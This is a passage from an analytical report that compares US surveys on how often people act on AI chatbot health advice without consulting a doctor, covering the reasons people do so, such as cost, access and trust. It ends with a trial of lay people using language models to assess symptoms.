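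Fraud by people may still be the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys. He concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English. Some genuine participants also let a chatbot write for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Participants have little reason to copy or paste when they only have to tick one box.

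AI-written answers could still distort a survey about AI in particular. Zhang and colleagues asked everyone how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. If such respondents also exaggerate how much they rely on chatbots for health, they would inflate the 15.2% figure.

### Whether the sample has too many AI users

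Even if every respondent was a real person answering honestly, the survey could overstate how many Americans acted on AI medical advice without a doctor if its sample included too many chatbot users. In this survey, 64% named a chatbot, compared with the 51% Pew Research Center found in June. Rapid growth in use does not explain the gap, because Pew's figure had risen only two points since February, from 49%.

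The survey by eHealth leans the same way. It found that 49% of insured Americans had used AI for medical advice, while KFF's nationally representative poll found that 31% had sought health information from AI in the past year. eHealth's sample was "census-balanced", but matching the population on traits such as age or region does not necessarily produce the right share of AI users. The different time periods probably also explain some of the gap.

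This effect is easy to estimate if only chatbot users can act on a chatbot's advice. The 15.2% who said they did so are 24% of the 64% who named a chatbot. Applying that rate to Pew's 51% gives about 12% of adults. This probably corrects too much, because some people named a product they don't use, and insured adults, who have higher incomes on average, are likely to use chatbots more than Americans as a whole. It also overlaps with the correction for careless answers, because people who tick boxes at random inflate both the share who name a chatbot and the share who say they acted on its advice.

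## Why other surveys put the share between 5 and 31 percent

Several other surveys from late 2025 and 2026 measured something close to what Insuranceopedia did. Converted to shares of all American adults, their results range from about 5% to about 31%. Much of that spread exists because the pollsters asked about different acts over different periods.

Two of the surveys in the table are new to this report. YouGov, a polling company, asked 2,494 adults in mid-July 2026 where they had first turned for health information. Talker Research polled 1,000 millennial parents and 1,000 members of the general public for MD Live, which provides virtual doctor's appointments. Talker News' *Trust robots over doctors?* (2026) reported the results on 29 October. The table also includes the April Pollfish survey by a medical-testing website. The sections below the table explain each conversion.

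| Survey | Dates | Sample | Panel | Base and result | Recall period | Act counted | Share of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Health and Gallup | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5,660 adults | Probability-based | 14% of recent AI health users | 30 days | Did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen | 5–6% |
| YouGov | July 2026 | 2,494 adults | Opt-in | 8% of adults | 3 months | Turned to AI first for health information | 8% |
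| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 adults | Mostly probability-based panel, plus random phone numbers | 42% of those who asked AI about physical health | 1 year | Did not follow up with a provider | 12% |
| Medical-testing website | April 2026 | 1,000 adults who had seen a provider in the past year | Opt-in | 16.6% of the sample | Current habit | Skip primary care and manage their health through AI | 13% or more |
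| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Probability-based | 29% of chatbot users | "Ever use" | Use a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor | 15% |
| Insuranceopedia | July 2026 | 1,250 insured adults | Opt-in | 15.2% of insured adults | Not reported | Skipped, delayed or sought treatment without first consulting a doctor | 15–17% |
| Talker News | Published Oct 2026 | 1,000 millennial parents and 1,000 others | Not reported | 63% of AI health users | Not reported | Followed AI advice without first checking with a professional | About 21%, using Pew's share of users |
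| eHealth | May 2026 | More than 1,000 adults | Not reported | 63% of insured AI health users | Not reported | Acted on AI advice without consulting a doctor | About 31% |

Surveys can classify the same patient differently depending on what they ask. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. If she acts on an answer, eHealth would count her. KFF would count her if she never followed up with a provider. Gallup would count her only if she would otherwise have gone to see a provider in the past month, and skipping a phone call may not qualify.

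### People who skipped a visit

Gallup asked the narrowest question, whether there had "ever been a time" in the past 30 days when information or advice from AI led respondents not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Of recent AI health users, 14% said yes, which Gallup projected to 14 million adults, or about 5% of the adult population.

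That projection looks like a mistake at first. The same press release says 66 million Americans, a quarter of adults, have used AI for health information, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. 14 million people would be 14% of users only if there were 100 million users, or roughly 38% of adults.

Gallup's other results show where the extra users come from. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* lists the share of all respondents who had asked AI about each topic in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese give percentages for most of the same topics, but as shares of recent users. Dividing the first percentage by the second for the same topic gives the share of adults Gallup counted as recent users.

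| Topic | Share of all adults | Share of recent users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Interpreting medical information | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| A diagnosis or condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |

The base is therefore about 40% of adults. The response count also fits this, since 2,407 of the 5,660 respondents, or 43% before weighting, answered the question about skipped visits. Taking 14% of 40% gives 5.6% of adults, or about 15 million people, and rounding in the percentages can account for the extra million.

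These figures conflict, since 40% of adults cannot have used AI for health in the past month if only 25% have ever done so. Probably the 25% said yes to a general question about healthcare information, while the 40% ticked at least one item on a list of topics. Someone who asked AI about protein in lentils may not think of that as healthcare until they see "nutrition" on the list.

Gallup also defined AI broadly. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* shows that 61% of recent users had used a conversational tool such as ChatGPT. Others had used only AI summaries in search results, fitness watches, nutrition apps or similar tools. Conversational users were therefore about 24% of adults (61% of 40%), close to the 25% in Gallup's headline. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people asked about "AI tools or chatbots" mostly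 think of chatbots.

If chatbot users skipped visits at the same rate as other recent users, about 3.4% of adults, or 9 million people, did so in a month. So the figure that seemed to suggest an error in Gallup's arithmetic may be a reasonable estimate for chatbots alone, and it is the better one to compare with Insuranceopedia's.

West Health also says in its press release that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". Those are probably the people who answered no to the same question. If so, the description is wrong, because someone who was healthy all month and had no reason to see a provider would also have answered no.

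Two commercial surveys of similar behaviour found higher shares. In eHealth's survey, 36% of AI users said the advice led them not to get care, which is 17.6% of all insured adults and about three times Gallup's share. But eHealth's reported result isn't limited to a 30-day period or to people who would otherwise have sought care.

TechTarget's *Amid mounting care access barriers, young adults seek health AI* reports a survey of more than 2,000 employed adults by the insurer Aflac and Kantar Profiles. Among Gen Z, 18% said they won't book an appointment until they have exhausted AI and other online tools or their condition gets worse, compared with 14% of millennials and under 5% of older generations. Applying these rates to the age distribution in the poll by KFF (2026) suggests that between 7% and 10% of adults delay booking in this way. The figures include people who rely on ordinary search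 engines, and they describe what people usually do rather than what they did on a particular occasion, but they are one of the few measures of delay.

### People who did not follow up

KFF's figure takes two steps. In its poll, 29% of adults had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 42% of those people did not follow up with a doctor or other provider, according to KFF's *Poll* (2026):

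29% × 42% ≈ 12%

The second percentage comes from 407 respondents and has a margin of error of 6 points, so the result could be anywhere from about 10% to 14%. KFF's figures by age are consistent with that range. Among adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults. Since 36% of adults under 30 had asked, more than half of those who asked (21 out of 36) did not follow up.

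In KFF's poll, 16% of adults had asked AI about mental health, and 58% of them did not follow up with a professional, which is about 9% of all adults. This group overlaps with the previous one by an unknown amount, so the share who did not follow up on at least one of the two kinds of AI advice is between 12% and 21%.

The 12% in KFF's survey who did not follow up with a doctor did not necessarily go without care they needed. KFF's question covered anyone who had sought information or advice, including people who asked things that need no follow-up, such as how much vitamin D is in an egg. The 12% also leaves out one of the cases doctors would worry about most, a person who ignored chest pain for three weeks on a chatbot's advice and then saw a cardiologist. And because the question covers a whole year, someone who asked about ten complaints and saw a doctor about one of them could truthfully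 say they followed up.

KFF's 12% is therefore a poor measure of forgone care, even though the poll is good. It is better evidence of how often AI is the last source people consult.

### People who acted in any way

The highest figure comes from eHealth, which found that 63% of insured AI users had acted on the guidance without consulting a doctor:

49% × 63% ≈ 31%

This figure covers only insured adults. The share of all adults would be 28% if no uninsured adults did the same, and 32% if they did it more often than insured adults, in proportion to their greater use of AI for health in KFF's data.

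"Acted on the guidance" is a broad phrase that would cover drinking more water, buying an antacid or going to bed early. In eHealth's survey, 63% of users said they acted on the guidance, but only 36% said the advice led them not to get care. At least 27% of users must therefore have acted in some other way, either by taking minor steps like these or by seeking care.

The sample size adds uncertainty. EMARKETER's *Nearly Three-Quarters of AI Health Users Make Medical Care Decisions* (2026) reports that eHealth ran two surveys of more than 2,000 adults in total. If about 1,000 people answered the questions about AI and nine in ten had insurance, roughly 440 of them were AI users. The 63% would then have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, even if the sample were random.

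Talker Research also found 63%. Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?* reports that this share of AI users admitted to following AI health advice without first confirming it with a professional. Among millennial parents who used AI for health, 58% had followed unconfirmed advice about their children.

The article does not give the share of Talker's respondents who used AI for health, so the 63% can't be converted directly to a share of all adults. Using Pew's 34% of adults as the user base would make it about 21% of adults, and using eHealth's 49% would make it 31%. Half of Talker's sample were millennial parents, and it is unclear from the article whether the 63% combines both halves or how Talker recruited them. Users in the poll reported asking an average of nine medical questions a week, so the sample may have included some very heavy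 users or some careless answers. MD Live also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells the kind of consultation these people skipped.

Still, two separate polls with similar questions found the same share, and a third result is at least compatible with it. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports that 41% of users check what AI tells them by talking to a healthcare professional, so 59% did not name that as one of their checks. Most people who use AI for health have probably followed one of its suggestions at some point without asking a doctor, as people do with advice from pharmacists, websites and product labels.

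### People who say they have replaced their doctor

In the medical-testing website's survey, 16.6% of respondents said they skip primary care and manage their health through AI. That includes 9.9% who combine AI with urgent care or telehealth, so they still see clinicians, just not a regular one. The other 6.7% said that AI guides their decisions and that they see a doctor only when the AI recommends it.

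Everyone in the sample had visited a healthcare provider in the past 12 months, so the survey missed people who had stopped seeing doctors, and its 16.6% can't be converted exactly into a share of all adults. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. If about that many had visited one, the 16.6% would be about 13% of all adults, before counting anyone in the remaining fifth.

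Some of the survey's other results are hard to believe. More than a quarter of respondents said they order their own lab tests specifically for AI to analyse, and about 4% of the whole sample said they do so at least monthly. Among respondents who called their own health excellent, 56% said AI had found a condition that their doctor had missed, compared with 11% of those in poor health. The figure should be higher for people in poor health, since they have more conditions for a doctor to miss. Some respondents may have chosen the most positive answer to every question, which would help explain the pattern. The survey used Pollfish, as Insuranceopedia did, so these results are also a slight reason to doubt the 15.2% figure.

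### People who asked AI or started with it

Pew and YouGov did not ask whether people acted on a chatbot's advice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 29% of chatbot users use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor or other provider. Chatbot users were 51% of adults, so this group was about 15% of all adults. Some of them went to a doctor because the chatbot advised it, and others presumably ignored the answer.

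The number of people who made such a decision could be higher than Pew's figure. A person who asks AI what is causing a rash, reads that it is probably eczema and stays at home has decided not to see a doctor without asking whether to go. KFF's 16% figure for help deciding whether to seek care has the same limitation. KFF also found that 7% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, a group that overlaps with the 16%.

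YouGov found that 8% of adults had turned to AI first for health information in the past three months, compared with 24% who turned first to search engines and 22% to healthcare professionals. The 8% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share who acted on AI advice alone, because people who start with AI may then see a doctor, while people who start with Google may later ask ChatGPT and never see one. But if 31% of adults have acted on AI advice without a doctor, the 8% figure suggests that most of them still don't go to AI first.

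### How much each difference matters

The gap between eHealth and Gallup can be broken down by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eHealth's result: any action without a doctor | 49% × 63% | 31% |
| Count only people whom the advice led not to get care | 49% × 36% | 18% |
| Use Gallup's share of AI health users | 40% × 36% | 14% |
| Use Gallup's rate of skipped visits | 40% × 14% | 6% |

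About half of the 25-point gap disappears when both figures describe people who stayed away from care. The difference in the share of users explains much less. The last step accounts for about 9 points and combines Gallup's 30-day limit, its requirement that the person would otherwise have sought care, and its better panel. The published results can't separate these effects. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, and eHealth's percentages describe only insured adults, but which act each survey asks about would matter in any reasonable order.

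The comparison probably understates the effect of the user base, because Gallup's 40% includes people who only read search summaries or checked a smartwatch. KFF found that 29% of adults ask chatbots about health at least monthly. Using that figure in the third row would give a result of 10%.

Recall periods have a less obvious effect. Gallup's figure is the lowest in the table, but it covers only a month. If a different 5.6% of adults skipped a visit each month, the share who had done so at least once in a year would be:

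$$1-(1-0.056)^{12} \approx 50\%$$

No survey comes close to that. If the same people skipped a visit every month, the annual share would stay at 5.6%. The true share must lie between these two figures, but even an annual share of 15% would require the average person in that group to skip a visit in four or five months of the year, and few people have that many visits to skip.

Gallup's monthly figure is probably too high, even though it is the lowest, because people often remember events as more recent than they were. Survey researchers call this telescoping. Someone asked about November can easily include a visit they skipped in August. The phrase "ever been a time" may have encouraged this by drawing attention away from the 30-day limit.

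Panel type has its largest effect on the share of people counted as AI users. Pew and KFF found that about a third of people were users, but commercial polls by eHealth, Aflac and Merck Manuals found higher shares. Aflac's was 47% of employed adults, and Merck Manuals' was more than 60% of Americans. Aflac's figure is higher partly because workers are younger than the population as a whole.

But an opt-in panel doesn't always produce a high number. YouGov's respondents also volunteered, and 18% had used AI to understand symptoms in the past three months, compared with Gallup's 23% in the past 30 days. YouGov's article is inconsistent about whether the 18% is of all adults or only of AI users. It is much more likely to be of all adults, because understanding symptoms tied for the most common use, and 18% would be very low among AI users. YouGov weighted its results by race, education and region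 as well as age and gender, which may have helped avoid a high number.

### Whether 15.2% is plausible

Insuranceopedia counted more acts than Gallup, apparently over a longer period, so its figure should be well above 5.6%. It should also be below 31%, because Insuranceopedia counted fewer acts than eHealth's 63% covers. Most people wouldn't call taking an antacid "seeking treatment", for example. The 15.2% figure falls within this range, but the range is wide enough that many other figures would too.

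In EMARKETER's breakdown of the eHealth survey, AI advice led 67% of AI users either to get care or not to get it. These are roughly the acts Insuranceopedia asked about, so the comparison is closer. Since eHealth puts AI users at 49% of insured adults, the 67% equals 33% of insured adults, more than double Insuranceopedia's 15.2%. The result is higher partly because eHealth found a large share of AI users. Using KFF's figure of 31% of insured adults, as reported by Texas 2036, lowers it to 21%. Some of those people would also have spoken to a doctor before acting, and excluding them would lower it further, possibly to about 15%.

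If 34% of adults use chatbots for health, as Pew found, then the 15.2% who let a chatbot's advice decide whether they got treatment make up a little under half of those users. That share is high but believable, given that about 44% of Pew's chatbot health users (15 out of 34) use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

Insuranceopedia's figure is probably about right for the share of insured adults who have ever acted on a chatbot's advice about whether to get care, though the true share could be several points higher or lower. It could be closer to 12% if the Pollfish sample included careless answers and too many chatbot users, while eHealth's results suggest it could be closer to 20%.

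It is a much worse guide to forgone care. Gallup's survey is the best available on that, because Gallup put its stricter question to 2,407 people from a randomly recruited panel. If weighting widened the margin of error for this group as much as it did for the full sample, the 14% is accurate to within about 2 points, which puts the share of all adults at roughly 5% to 6.5%. KFF's panel is as good, but its question doesn't establish that anyone skipped care, and eHealth's question establishes this only loosely.

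Gallup's result also casts doubt on the earlier estimate that 7.5% of insured adults have ever skipped or delayed treatment on a chatbot's advice. Even Gallup's chatbot-only figure of 3.4% in a month would mean that nearly half of the people who had ever done this did it in the same 30 days. Telescoping, in which people remember events as more recent than they were, can explain part of this, but 7.5% is probably also too low. A figure of around 10% would fit Gallup's result better, and it would mean that most of the people in Insuranceopedia's 15.2% had skipped or delayed treatment at least once.

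Gallup finished its fieldwork in December 2025, and the behaviour may have become more common since. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. Older adults see doctors more often than young ones, so they have more visits that AI advice could replace.

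## Why people decide without seeing a doctor

Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom want to know whether it is worth seeing a doctor. Rakesia Wilson, a 39-year-old assistant principal in Alabama, sometimes works up to 70 hours a week. She asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether she needs to take time off for an appointment or can monitor the problem herself, according to PBS. "I just don't necessarily have the time," she said of complaints that feel minor.

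Gallup, KFF and Pew all asked people why they use AI for health. KFF separated major reasons from minor ones, and TribLive reports some figures that combine the two. Pew published its results as shares of all adults, but the table shows them as shares of the 34% who use chatbots for health.

| Reason for asking AI | West Health and Gallup | KFF, major reason | KFF, major or minor reason | Pew Research Center |
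| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick answers | 71% | 65% | 90% | 82% |
| Research or a decision before a visit | 59% | 41% | Not reported | 44% |
| Cost | 27% did not want to pay for a visit, 14% could not | 19% | 46% | 65% |
| No doctor or appointment available | 16% | 18% | 45% | Not asked |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 18% | 36% | Not reported | 53% |

Pew's figure for cost is high because Pew asked about getting health information at little or no cost, which can also appeal to people who plan to see a doctor.

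These are all reasons for asking a chatbot, and people may have different reasons for then not seeing a doctor. Curiosity, which 67% of Gallup's recent users mentioned, probably leads to many questions but very few skipped visits. Cost and access are less common reasons, but they seem to matter more in the decision to skip the doctor. In KFF's poll, users under 30 were the most likely to cite both and were less likely than older users to follow up with a doctor.

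### The price of a visit

A quarter of Insuranceopedia's respondents said they used AI when they could not afford a doctor, and 19% of people who used AI for health gave KFF the same reason. TechTarget compares these figures, but the first is a share of all respondents and the second is a share of AI users only. KFF's figure amounts to about 6% of all adults, or about 15% if people who called cost a minor reason are included. Insuranceopedia's figure is much higher than either, even though everyone it surveyed had insurance. Its question may have been looser, or its sample may have included too many chatbot users.

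In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Richer people use chatbots for health more, but a large gap remains among all adults. Multiplying Gallup's percentages by Pew's figures for use suggests that about 9% of lower-income adults (32% of 28%) and 1% of upper-income adults (2% of 48%) have used AI for this reason. This estimate is rough because the two pollsters define income groups and users differently.

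Among Gallup's recent users, 27% did not want to pay for a visit and 14% were unable to, so at least 13% could have paid but did not want to. For them, price was one consideration among several, and they might skip the visit if a free answer seemed good enough.

People with insurance may still have to pay for a visit. A deductible is the amount a patient must pay for care each year before the insurer starts paying for most services. A copayment is a fixed charge for a service, such as $30 for an appointment. Some plans charge only the copayment for an ordinary visit, while others make patients pay the full price until they meet the deductible.

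Most workers with single coverage through an employer (88%) have a deductible, according to Shutt's *Cost of employer-sponsored health insurance plans rises again* (2026). KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) puts the average deductible at $1,955. If a visit costs $150 and the plan doesn't cover office visits until the deductible is met, a patient with that deductible could pay in full for 13 visits in a year. Deductibles average $2,624 at small firms and $1,772 at large ones, and 38% of covered workers have a deductible of at least $2,000, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Workers are paying more for job-based health insurance, KFF finds* (2026).

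In eHealth's survey, 53% of insured adults had avoided care over cost in the previous 12 months, including 32% who had done so at least twice. Many of them may not have known what the visit would cost, since 56% of respondents could not accurately define "deductible" and 33% could not define "copayment". Patients who can't predict the bill may well assume it will be high.

Price is only part of the explanation. eHealth also found that 56% of insured adults had skipped an annual wellness checkup at least once in the past five years, even though most plans cover those checkups in full. Presumably some did not know the checkup was free, and others had no time or did not want to go.

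### Getting an appointment

Lack of access was mainly a reason for younger users. Among people under 30 in KFF's survey who used AI for health, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The age gap for cost was smaller, with 29% of the younger group and 12% of the older group citing it. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost and 25% cited access.

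Money and insurance explain part of the age difference, because young adults are more likely to be uninsured and to have low incomes. Insuranceopedia surveyed only insured people, so its youngest respondents probably faced fewer of these barriers than young Americans in general. That could help explain why its respondents aged 35 to 44 were more likely than average to act on AI advice alone, even though young adults use chatbots for health the most.

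Even people with a regular doctor usually can't reach one at 11 p.m. In Gallup's survey, 42% of recent users had wanted help outside normal business hours. A third of Insuranceopedia's respondents said chatbots were better sources of medical or insurance information because they are always available. Late at night, the realistic alternatives are an emergency department, a telephone nurse line or waiting until morning. Someone who asks ChatGPT and goes to bed has acted without a doctor, but may not have consulted one that night anyway.

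Patients can also see laboratory results online before a doctor has called to explain them, and 28% of the AI users in KFF's survey said this was a major reason for turning to AI.

People who have a doctor and can afford a visit may still lack the time for one. In Gallup's survey, 21% of recent users said they did not have time to make an appointment, while 14% said they could not pay. Hourly workers may face both problems, since a visit during working hours can cost them wages on top of the bill.

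Another 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Cheaper or faster appointments would do little for these patients, because the conversation itself puts them off. With a chatbot, they can take their time and repeat a question as often as they like.

People who can easily reach a doctor may have no reason to rely on AI instead. Tamara Ruppart, a 47-year-old director in Los Angeles, has doctors in her husband's family, which most people don't. She told the Associated Press that she contacts them instead of using AI. She has a family history of breast cancer and thinks a chatbot is too risky.

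### How much people trust the answers

Surveys appear to contradict each other on how much users trust AI health information. Raynes and Maese report that 33% of Gallup's recent users trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, with only 4% trusting it strongly. But 82% of eHealth's AI users trusted the medical advice they received, including 29% who trusted it completely.

Much of the gap comes from the wording. eHealth's published answers add up to 100% without a neutral option (82% trusted the advice, 17% mostly distrusted it and 1% completely distrusted it), so undecided people apparently had to choose a side. In addition, Gallup asked about AI health information in general, while eHealth asked about the advice people had been given, and a person can doubt chatbots overall but still trust what one told them about their own knee.

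The missing neutral option can't explain the whole difference between the surveys, because even if all of Gallup's neutral respondents had chosen trust, the total would be only 66%. It also can't explain why so many more people trusted AI completely in one survey than trusted it strongly in the other, since someone with complete trust would not have picked a neutral answer.

KFF's poll helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of the sample. Like Gallup, KFF recruited most of its respondents at random. It found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, and "a fair amount" is an easy standard to meet. Its result is 36 points from Gallup's despite the similar panels, so wording probably accounts for most of the difference between Gallup and eHealth. The other 13 points, between KFF and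 eHealth, could easily come from eHealth's sample, which seems to include more AI enthusiasts.

According to KFF, only 18% of adults who had not used AI for physical health trusted it, a much smaller share than among those who had. Some non-users avoid AI because they distrust it, and some users presumably came to trust it after getting answers that seemed right. A single survey cannot show which effect is larger.

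### Why people act on advice they half trust

People don't need to trust a chatbot very much to act on its advice. They only need to trust it enough to change a close decision. Suppose a patient thinks there is a probability *p* that a symptom is serious, that missing a serious problem would do harm worth *L* dollars, and that a visit costs *c* dollars in fees and lost pay. Staying home makes sense to the patient if:

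$$p \times L < c$$

Say *p* is 10%, *L* is $5,000 and *c* is $250. The expected harm is $500, so the patient should go. Now a chatbot says the symptom is probably harmless. The patient is sceptical, and thinks it would give that answer in 80% of harmless cases but also in 30% of serious ones. The probability that the problem is serious becomes:

$$p = \frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.80} = 4\%$$

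The expected harm falls to $200, less than the cost of the visit, so the patient stays home. This patient believes the chatbot would miss nearly a third of serious problems but still acts on its advice. Someone with the same symptom and the same doubts, but a $30 copayment and no lost pay, would see the doctor.

Few people do this calculation, and the numbers are invented, but the example shows how cost and trust together affect the decision. A survey that measures only trust will not predict who acts. Waiting also feels safer than it looks in the formula, because a patient who stays home today can usually see a doctor tomorrow if the pain gets worse.

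The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *Nearly Half of Consumers Trust AI as Much as or More Than* (2026) reports on 2,001 privately insured adults aged 21 to 64. When making healthcare decisions, 55% trusted their provider more than AI or digital health assistants, and 45% trusted the tools at least as much. Even people who trust their provider more may use a free tool if seeing the doctor costs $150.

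People's confidence in their own judgment probably matters too. A later KFF poll found that most people who use social media or AI for health information believe they can tell true information from false. KFF suggests this may be why few of them check the information with a doctor or another source.

### Whether education makes a difference

Coupland's claim that education and digital literacy make little difference is hard to test directly. Pew found that 44% of college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less, but those figures don't show who acts on the advice. KFF reports the ages of people who did not follow up with a doctor, but not their education.

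If users at every level of education were equally likely to act, about 20% of graduates would have done so, compared with 10% of people with a high school education or less. Insuranceopedia's survey could have detected a gap that large, because with 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. But it could have missed a real gap of 4 points, and "don't make much difference" would be a natural way to describe the result.

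Coupland could also be right about the total because two effects cancel out. Graduates ask chatbots about health more often, but people with less education have lower incomes on average, so those who do ask are more likely to be unable to afford a doctor. If the two effects are about equally strong, the same share of each group will have acted on AI advice alone, for different reasons. Education would still matter, since lower prices for doctor visits might change what less educated people do but have little effect on graduates.

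Insuranceopedia's use of Pollfish also tends to hide differences between education groups, because less educated people who take surveys in apps are probably more comfortable online than less educated Americans in general. This is an even bigger problem for the claim about digital literacy, because people who struggle with technology rarely answer surveys inside phone games, so we can't learn much about them from this sample.

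### What people did before chatbots

People were diagnosing themselves online long before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Health Online 2013* (2013), a telephone survey of 3,014 American adults in August and September 2012, found that 35% had at some point gone online to work out what medical condition they or someone else might have. As with chatbots now, this was more common among younger, richer and more educated people. It was about equally common among people with and without insurance.

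Of these online diagnosers, 46% did not talk to a medical professional about what they found. Since the diagnosers were 35% of adults, that is about 16% of all adults, almost the same as Insuranceopedia's 15.2%. Some saw a clinician but didn't mention what they had found online. A smaller share of the diagnosers, 35%, said they had not visited a clinician for an opinion. That is about 12% of all adults, which matches the share in KFF's 2026 poll who asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up.

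These percentages match partly by chance. Pew asked whether people had ever diagnosed a condition online, while KFF asked about the past year, so the behaviour may be more frequent now than the match suggests. Pew also included searches for other people. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that chatbots created people's willingness to decide without a doctor.

The motives for searching online were similar. Fox (2013), who led the Pew study, said online health information was "available day or night, at no cost". About a quarter of people who looked for health information online had been asked to pay for it, and only 2% of them did.

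People also skip care for reasons unrelated to AI. eHealth's 53% is the highest of several estimates of how many insured adults avoid care over cost. ValuePenguin found 29%. A second eHealth survey, in June 2026, found that 42% of Americans had skipped or delayed care in the past year because of inflation. The wording of the question clearly affects the results a great deal, but even the lowest figure is nearly twice Insuranceopedia's 15.2%.

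Another Pollfish survey offers the fairest comparison because it probably shares some of Insuranceopedia's biases. Medical Economics (2025) reports that 38% of 2,500 insured adults under 65 had delayed or skipped care or medication over cost in the past 12 months. That is about four or five times the 7.5% to 10% of insured adults who have probably ever skipped or delayed treatment on a chatbot's advice. Many people in the chatbot group must also belong to the cost group, and some would have skipped or delayed treatment without a chatbot's advice.

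Without AI, most of the others would probably have used a search engine or asked someone they knew. In Pew's 2012 survey, 60% of adults turned to friends and family during their last serious health issue. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, told the Associated Press that AI tools are an upgraded version of the Google health searches people have done for decades.

Chatbots may reassure people more often than search engines do. In 2012, 46% of people who looked online for a diagnosis said what they found led them to think they needed a doctor, while 38% thought they could deal with the condition at home. In EMARKETER's breakdown of the eHealth survey, somewhat more people were led away from care than towards it. This is weak evidence, because the surveys asked different questions and people who already planned to see a doctor could tell eHealth that the advice changed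 nothing. But it fits how the tools work. A search for "headache" returns pages that mention brain tumours, while a chatbot can ask how long the headache has lasted and suggest drinking water.

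## How reliable AI advice is when a lay person acts on it

Drinking some water is good advice for most headaches but dangerous advice for a few. Telling them apart requires triage, which is deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and the patient may reach hospital too late as a result. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than needed, which wastes the patient's time and money and takes an appointment that someone else could have used.

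A chatbot's advice helps only if the person describes the problem, the chatbot asks about any missing details and recommends the right level of care, and the person understands the answer and acts on it. Researchers have found failures at each of these steps.

### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well lay people assess symptoms with a language model's help. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, and recruited 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what they would do, such as call their family doctor or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama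 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which didn't use a chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, The Decoder reports. Chatbot users therefore did worse than the control group at identifying conditions and no better at choosing a course of action.

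Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This fits the diagnosis results, where accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when ordinary people used the models, much better than it fits the triage results. Even with every fact, the models chose the wrong level of care in almost 44% of cases, and accuracy fell by only another 12 points when ordinary people used them. The triage results are more relevant to Insuranceopedia's 15.2% figure, which is about people deciding whether to get treatment.

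The researchers conclude in their summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with AI. The diagnosis results support that, but the trial found no clear advantage either way on level of care.

The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real stomach ache can say where it hurts, while a participant knew only what the scenario said and had little reason to worry about getting it wrong. On the other hand, the scenarios gave participants a tidy list of symptoms to copy, which real patients don't have. The models were state of the art in late 2024, so the trial can't show how people would do with the chatbots of late 2026.

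### What people tell the chatbot

One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The missing details would probably have led the chatbot to the right answer, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), which reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from similar omissions. That share is a rough estimate because the researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

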